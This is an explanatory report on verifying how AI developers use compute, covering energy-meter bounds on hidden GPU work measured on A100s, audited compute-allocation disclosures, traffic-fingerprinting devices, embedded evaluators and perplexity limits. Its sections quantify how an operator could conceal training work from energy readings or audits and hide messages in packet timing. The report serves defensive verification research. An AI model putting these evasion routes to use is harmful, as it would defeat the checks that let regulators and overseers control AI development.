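Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work takes up a share h of the machine's capacity, at most 1 − h of the time is free, which gives

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ.

The operator has to stay within both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Declared operations as a share of the machine's capacity | Chosen by the operator |
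| r_high, r_low | Most and least energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
| r_hidden | Least extra energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP | Difference between the highest and lowest overhead power | 41.2 W |
| F | Peak speed in the declared format | 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second |
| γ (gamma) | Peak speed in the hidden work's format ÷ F | 2 |

These values are for declared work with 16-bit numbers and hidden work with 8-bit integers, which an A100 can process twice as fast, so β can exceed 1. If the declared work takes up 40% of the chip's capacity, 60% of its time is left. With enough spare energy, the chip could perform 1.2 times as many hidden 8-bit operations in that time as it could perform 16-bit operations in the whole period.

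With the A100 values, the energy limit is about 2.14 × h + 0.26 and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h).

| Share of capacity declared (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The more work an operator declares, the more energy it can use to conceal undeclared work, but the less time it has left to do that work. The worst case is 1.16, when the operator declares 42% of capacity. Above that share, the energy reading tells a verifier nothing beyond what the number of chips and the declared work already show. The reading is most useful when the operator claims that its chips did little or nothing.

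An ordinary training run has a utilisation close to 42%, so the verifier can't tell from an energy total whether the chips spent the rest of their time waiting, as in an honest run, or doing hidden work. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, report average utilisation of about 25% over 608 training jobs on H100s at one commercial cluster. At that level, the formula gives a β of about 0.79.

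### Measurements on an A100

To find how much energy declared work uses, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of the same size in 60 combinations of number format, memory arrangement and data. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in AI, and the size of the matrices determines exactly how many operations it takes. To measure overhead, they left the GPU idle in several states. It drew 62.9 W when cold and up to 96.2 W just after heavy work, and they widened this range by 5% at each end to allow for measurement error.

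Hidden work required a different experiment because it runs on a chip that would draw some power anyway. The researchers ran a fixed amount of 16-bit work in a ten-second period, added increasing amounts of 8-bit work, and measured how much the total energy rose. Each added operation used 0.53 pJ. They used the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 0.51 pJ, to avoid understating how much work an operator could hide.

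The figure of 1.16 could be too high, since it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible in the same run. It also relies on the speeds Nvidia publishes. At the speeds the researchers reached, 8-bit work was only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, which would make β 0.91.

It could also be too low. The researchers did not have permission to control the GPU's clock speed, which determines its voltage, and the speed hardly varied while they measured the energy used by declared work. An operator that controls its own chips could vary the speed much more, which would widen the range of energy use.

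Pairs of jobs run on a second A100 tested how much computation an operator could hide. The honest job did its declared work with data that took more energy to process, then sat idle. The dishonest job did the same number of declared operations with data that took less energy, and used the energy it saved on hidden 8-bit work. In the most successful pair, declared work took up 0.216 of the machine's capacity and hidden work took up 0.41, while total energy stayed within the range the verifier would accept. The formula allows 0.72 of hidden work at that level of declared work. The true worst case for this GPU lies between 0.41 and 1.16, unless the wider range of voltages raises it.

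The danger may be smaller than the dishonest job suggests, because that job's hidden operations used only 0.54 pJ each, about the same as multiplying zeros, which trains nothing. When the researchers ran a layer of a real language model with 8-bit numbers, each operation used at least 2.5 pJ. At 2.5 pJ per operation, the same spare energy would be enough for only about 9% of the machine's capacity.

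The operator would also have to do its declared work with data that takes little energy to process. Realistic data turned out to use nearly as much energy as data chosen to use the most. An operator that needed the result of its declared work would therefore save little energy, but one that declared worthless calculations as cover could choose low-energy data and save much more.

### What the verifier needs to narrow the range

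The figure of 1.16 applies only if the verifier has confirmed the declared number format. Without this check, the range of possible energy use for the declared work would be about 17 times as wide. Kimpson and colleagues then add further checks and assumptions cumulatively.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
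| The chip's clock speed, and how the work used memory | No figure |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 |

Re-executing the declared work makes the largest absolute difference. Baker and colleagues proposed doing this on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The operator hands over the code and data, and the verifier repeats the work, checks the result and measures the energy used. The operator can then no longer use data that takes less energy to process and claim to have used data that takes more. For a frontier run, a verifier would probably repeat only a random sample of the work.

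The verifier's chips will not use exactly the same energy as the operator's. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the energy per operation agreed to within 2–3%. Their β of 0.34 allows for a difference of 0.05 pJ per operation, slightly more than they measured. If the verifier had to use another manufacturer's chips and the difference were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

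Re-execution also depends on knowing the clock speed. If the operator could have run its chips at a different speed, and so a different voltage, the verifier's measurement doesn't show how much energy the original work used, and β stays at about 1. The chip could report its clock speed with a secure signature, the operator could agree to run at a fixed speed, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the frequency. None of these methods is ready, so the most useful step in the table is not yet available, even to a verifier with a trusted cluster.

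The next step, from 0.34 to 0.071, assumes that the operator would not hide calculations that use as little energy as multiplying zeros, because they would be useless. This is reasonable, but the minimum energy per operation comes from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, which the researchers ran in two configurations but did not train. The layer's 8-bit operations also used more energy each than those in the most energy-intensive 16-bit matrix multiplication in the earlier experiment, partly because the layer did some of its work with 16-bit numbers. Better software could probably reduce the energy needed, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful work uses this much.

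This assumption helps even without re-execution. Putting 2.53 pJ into the formula in place of 0.51 lowers β from 1.16 to about 0.40.

The last step excludes the overhead of a cold GPU from the range, because a chip that has been working throughout the period can't be cold. About 70% of the remaining β of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead directly through a trusted device, β would fall to 0.030.

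Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier that knows the hidden work used 16-bit numbers. Knowing this lowers the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66. They think this is a fair assumption for secret training on A100s, because 8-bit integers are poorly suited to pre-training. It is less safe for newer chips, because developers can train on them with 8-bit floating-point numbers, as DeepSeek did with V3.

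### A month on 100,000 H100s

Nobody has published the same measurements for H100s, so applying these results to a modern cluster is an extrapolation. At peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. If β were the same as for an A100, an energy reading could not rule out the following amounts of hidden work.

| β | Hidden operations in 30 days | Compared with 10^26 | Compared with 10^25 |
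|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (worst case) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3 times | 30 times |
| 0.41 (demonstrated) | 1.05 × 10^26 | Just above | 10 times |
| 0.34 (with re-execution) | 8.7 × 10^25 | Just below | 9 times |
| 0.059 (strictest conditions) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% | 1.5 times |

Even under the strictest conditions, a month of readings from this cluster could not rule out a secret run above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ruling one out would require a β below 0.039, which the verifier might reach by measuring overhead directly. The readings could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only for a while, because the allowance grows with time. At a β of 0.059, the allowance would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 200 days. Ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the proposed treaty's ban applies, would require a β of about 0.004 for the same cluster and month.

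H100s may well behave differently from A100s. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation, less than the 0.77 pJ that Kimpson and colleagues measured for the least energy-intensive hidden 16-bit work on an A100. If the energy per operation fell by the same proportion for all work, the part of β that comes from declared work would not change, because it depends on the ratio between these energies. But nobody has measured how much an H100's energy per operation varies with the data, or how much its overhead varies.

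Newer chips could make β larger. Nvidia's GB200 can process 4-bit numbers up to four times as fast as 16-bit ones, and Pedersen and colleagues describe a large training run that mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers. If hidden work could run at four times the declared speed and nothing else changed, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56.

Metering a whole building adds uncertainty. The 41.2 W of unknown overhead per chip would come to about 4 MW for 100,000 chips, or less than 3% of the 150 MW such a cluster draws. Cooling uses much more power than that and changes with the weather, so a meter that included it would probably leave far more than 4 MW unexplained. The verifier would do better to meter the servers separately. Kimpson and colleagues did not extend their formula to many chips or work out how an operator might divide declared and hidden work among them.

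### Hardware operations and legal totals

All these figures count every operation the hardware performs, including the recomputation that the European rules leave out. An honest developer that declared only the total those rules require could therefore appear to be hiding computation.

If the declared computation is too high, the operator has more room to hide other work. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported 54% utilisation, while the hardware counters showed 26%. The software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design, inflating the total about threefold. The error was unintentional, but a verifier that accepted the software's figure would have expected the job to use much more energy than it needed, and an operator could have used the difference for hidden work.

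The hidden totals for the H100 cluster also need converting before anyone can compare them with a legal threshold. With the language-model layer's energy use and no re-execution, β is about 0.40, or 1.0 × 10^26 hidden operations. This still assumes the hidden work runs at the chip's full 8-bit speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, β falls to about 0.31, or 8 × 10^25 operations. If a quarter of those are recomputation, about 6 × 10^25 remain. By this rough estimate, the operator could not hide a run that reached the American threshold within the month, but it could hide one six times the European threshold.

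## A proposal for audited reports of how AI companies use compute

An energy reading is most useful to a verifier who knows what the chips were supposed to be doing. Current laws don't supply that information because they cover the training compute of particular models, not everything else developers' chips do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies account for all the compute they use, publish the result about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. They call these reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD).

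The proposal aims at "pacing", which means slowing the development of more capable AI. A company would first show how it divides its compute, then shift some of it from improving its models to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) is a version of the proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It gives a rough estimate that capping work on capabilities at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. Larsen and Dean add that they aren't very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

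Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. They would have companies reallocate compute only after automated AI research passed a danger threshold. But they think this would be impossible without preparation, so they want better public information about automated research and faster work on verification technology now.

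### From a log to a published report

In the first step, the company logs every workload in GPU-hours, along with the type of chip and the time it ran. The other details it logs depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Who ran it | What else the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee responsible | Code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
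| External inference | The customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The internal user's key | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The employee responsible | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the workload it monitors |

The log leaves out transcripts under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the company promises not to keep what a user sends.

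In the second step, the company adds up the hours and classifies them. It has to convert different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because it might give its researchers the newest chips and serve customers on older ones. Suppose it serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does research on 100,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast. Research then takes 50% of the GPU-hours but 71% of the computing capacity.

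AI systems and employees then sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities, even if it also makes them safer. The company separately estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result before and after a company shifts its compute.

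| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. The example is invented, but the first column is not far from what Anthropic's prospectus suggests. Anthropic spent about 27% of its compute and infrastructure budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, not counting free users, whom a VCAD report would count as customers.

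In the third step, the company publishes the percentages, its method, its chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If one percentage point of the 11% in the table's last column had gone to improving models, a sample of 30 would have about a 94% chance of including some of that work. Readers could recognise it only if the company described it honestly.

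Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect that a chief executive who could be liable for the figures would check them carefully. Liability would not stop executives who were willing to lie, or employees who hid work from them. Staff could also make the figures look better without lying, by settling each doubtful case in the company's favour. The fourth step is therefore a third-party audit.

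### Why the proposal covers the whole company

A rule about single training runs works only if someone can separate training a model from using it. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because a large share of its compute goes to inference. Customer traffic adds to the difficulty. If a company uses a finished model to answer a customer and later trains on the conversation, the same chip-hours also helped to develop the next model.

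AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it even harder to separate inference from research. An agent that writes code overnight is doing inference, but the experiments it launches are research. In Dean and Larsen's log, the agent's entry refers to those experiments, so an auditor can trace them back to the agent.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) anticipated part of this proposal. It distinguishes inference for outside users from inference within a developer's training programme, and warns that rapid growth in the first could derail governance based on training-compute thresholds.

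Little public evidence shows how developers divide their compute, especially for the frontier models of 2026. xAI says reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training for Grok 4. Denain and Wu report that final training runs take a low share of compute, which suggests that a regulator who looked only at those runs could miss most of a company's research.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives another reason to cover that research. If a rule delayed only large training runs, researchers could keep finding better methods. The next permitted run would then use all of them at once and might produce a sudden jump in ability, or someone could steal the methods before the run began. Lifland calls this a software overhang. A cap on all capabilities work would also slow the experiments that lead to better methods.

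The report also needs to define which compute counts as the company's. Epoch AI estimates what each developer uses rather than what it owns, so chips that Google rents to Anthropic don't count towards Google DeepMind's total. Dean and Larsen also count what a company uses. If the report covered only chips a developer owns, the developer could leave out the ones it rents.

Counting GPU-hours avoids the problem of unknown utilisation, because the count doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips worked. But the report then doesn't give training compute in FLOP. A company with the capacity of Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if it spent its whole 15% allowance on one run at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The company would be within the cap but well above the American threshold.

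### Could an audit be accurate to 6%?

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. This is an estimate, and no company appears to have tried the system.

Lifland divides the auditor's job into confirming that the visible compute did what the company claims and confirming that no other compute exists. Random checks work well for the first. If the company had falsified records covering 6% of its GPU-hours, and the auditor picked records in proportion to their hours, 49 checks would have a 95% chance of including a false one. The auditor would also have to recognise it as false. If only one false record in ten looked wrong on inspection, a 95% chance of catching one would take about 500 checks,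 which is still manageable.

Sampling the log cannot reveal chips that are missing from it. For a company with as much compute as Colossus 2, 6% of capacity is about 67,000 H100-equivalents, which would need roughly 100 MW if they were H100s. A site that large is hard to overlook, and renting the capacity would leave records in the company's accounts. For Anthropic, 6% of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 would have been $1.1 billion. Limiting the error to 6% therefore seems achievable for chips that a company buys or rents in its own name.

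Dean and Larsen worry more about work done for the developer on another company's compute, and about capabilities work that the developer puts in the wrong category. Lifland points out that a developer could use another company's models for its research, or let its own customer-facing models do research that later gets back to the developer. Auditors would find this hard to detect where the company keeps no transcripts. In the example, customers get 51% of compute after the shift, so using about an eighth of that share for such research would cause an error of six percentage points.

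Auditors may find it harder to check what counts as capabilities work than to check how many compute hours it used. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on and that still works when companies relabel their projects. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every activity by its real effect, so they would count doubtful work as capabilities work and ignore activities that use very little compute. If auditors find the categories too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would also count narrow safety work or product development as capabilities work.

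This makes it harder to understate capabilities work, but some useful safety research would count against the company's allowance. An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, includes a simpler option, in which a government imposes a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Auditors would not have to decide which research was permissible, but they would still have to check that the inference was really for customers.

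Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on what the audit is for. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. That is still less than a third of the 66% in Dean and Larsen's first example, so the cap would have slowed the company considerably. The same error is far too large for finding a secret training run, because 6% of the chips at a company with the capacity of Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days.

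### Recording the traffic for later checks

An auditor who relies on the company's log needs to know that nobody rewrote it before the audit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would preserve evidence of all data entering and leaving a data centre. An inspector could then compare the company's declarations with the data itself, whereas a probe that measures electrical current only lets an inspector compare declared work with its electrical signature.

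The device sits on the links between the data centre and the outside world, at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted for transit. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and ask for the matching data. The operator supplies it to a secure facility, which could rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the recorded outputs. If the operator had changed the data, the hash would no longer match.

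Even a huge amount of traffic requires few checks. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Each side also has to protect itself from the other. To prevent the operator from hiding messages in the timing of packets or in their headers, the device changes the timing and replaces some of the header numbers. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, lets the operator see everything sent to the verifier and confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other controls. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a wider system in which the secure facility would release only a result in a format that both sides had agreed on beforehand. For a VCAD audit, that result could be just the percentages.

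Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device could need a lot of storage in operation, because chatbots often send each token separately with about 200 bytes of extra data. If every 128 chips produced 100,000 tokens a second, as in the earlier example of bandwidth limits, 100,000 chips would send about 1.4 million gigabytes a day before compression.

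The design also depends on inspectors to make sure that all traffic passes through the device, and it doesn't cover undeclared data centres. It wouldn't directly stop a secret workload inside a declared data centre, but it would make the results hard to get out, especially large ones. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 TB, far too much to slip through a small leak, but the result of an experiment might be a single number. Cankaya and colleagues are working on additional taps inside the cluster that would record the data chips exchange as they calculate.

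### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators with the same kind of ongoing access as employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated training and safety practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models.

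In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation requiring such evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his other proposals, including risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before it uses a powerful new model to develop the next one.

Anthropic already works with evaluators who have inside access and plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. OpenAI had announced by early December that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to a weekly round-up by thezvi. None of these accounts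 mentions a commitment by either company to publish how it divides its compute.

An outsider could not confirm Anthropic's postponement from satellite images or electricity use, but an evaluator inside the company could look at the job schedule and talk to the engineers. The 14-day wait is harder to check because, as Lifland explains, a verifier would have to know that no internal workload was using the restricted model, that supposedly external users weren't doing the company's research with it, and that no compute was missing from the records. An evaluator would therefore need something like Dean and Larsen's log. Even then, an evaluator with access like an employee's may miss a project that the leadership hides from most employees.

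### Measuring the model instead of the compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers track how well their models predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Developers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

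A lower value means better predictions. The values below are for OpenAI's models on internal company code that the models had not trained on, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, each value corresponds to a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
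|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. He expects AI-driven research could bring rapid improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But he did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

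One advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that the limit would not need constant revision as training becomes more efficient. If a developer trains an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the compute total falls but the perplexity stays the same.

But perplexity mostly measures pre-training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came mainly from post-training and reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress, while a compute total that included reinforcement learning would have captured some of it.

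Companies' scores aren't directly comparable either, because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. If two models predicted a whole text equally well, but one company's software split it into 10% fewer tokens, that company would report a log-perplexity of 0.89 where the other reported 0.80. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would correct for the difference in splitting, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of their models had seen.

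For now, OpenAI reports these values itself. An evaluator with access to the base model could check them with little compute, since testing a model with a trillion active parameters on ten million tokens would take 1,000 H100s less than a minute. To enforce a limit, the evaluator would also have to know that the company had no better model elsewhere, which again requires an account of how the company had used all its chips.
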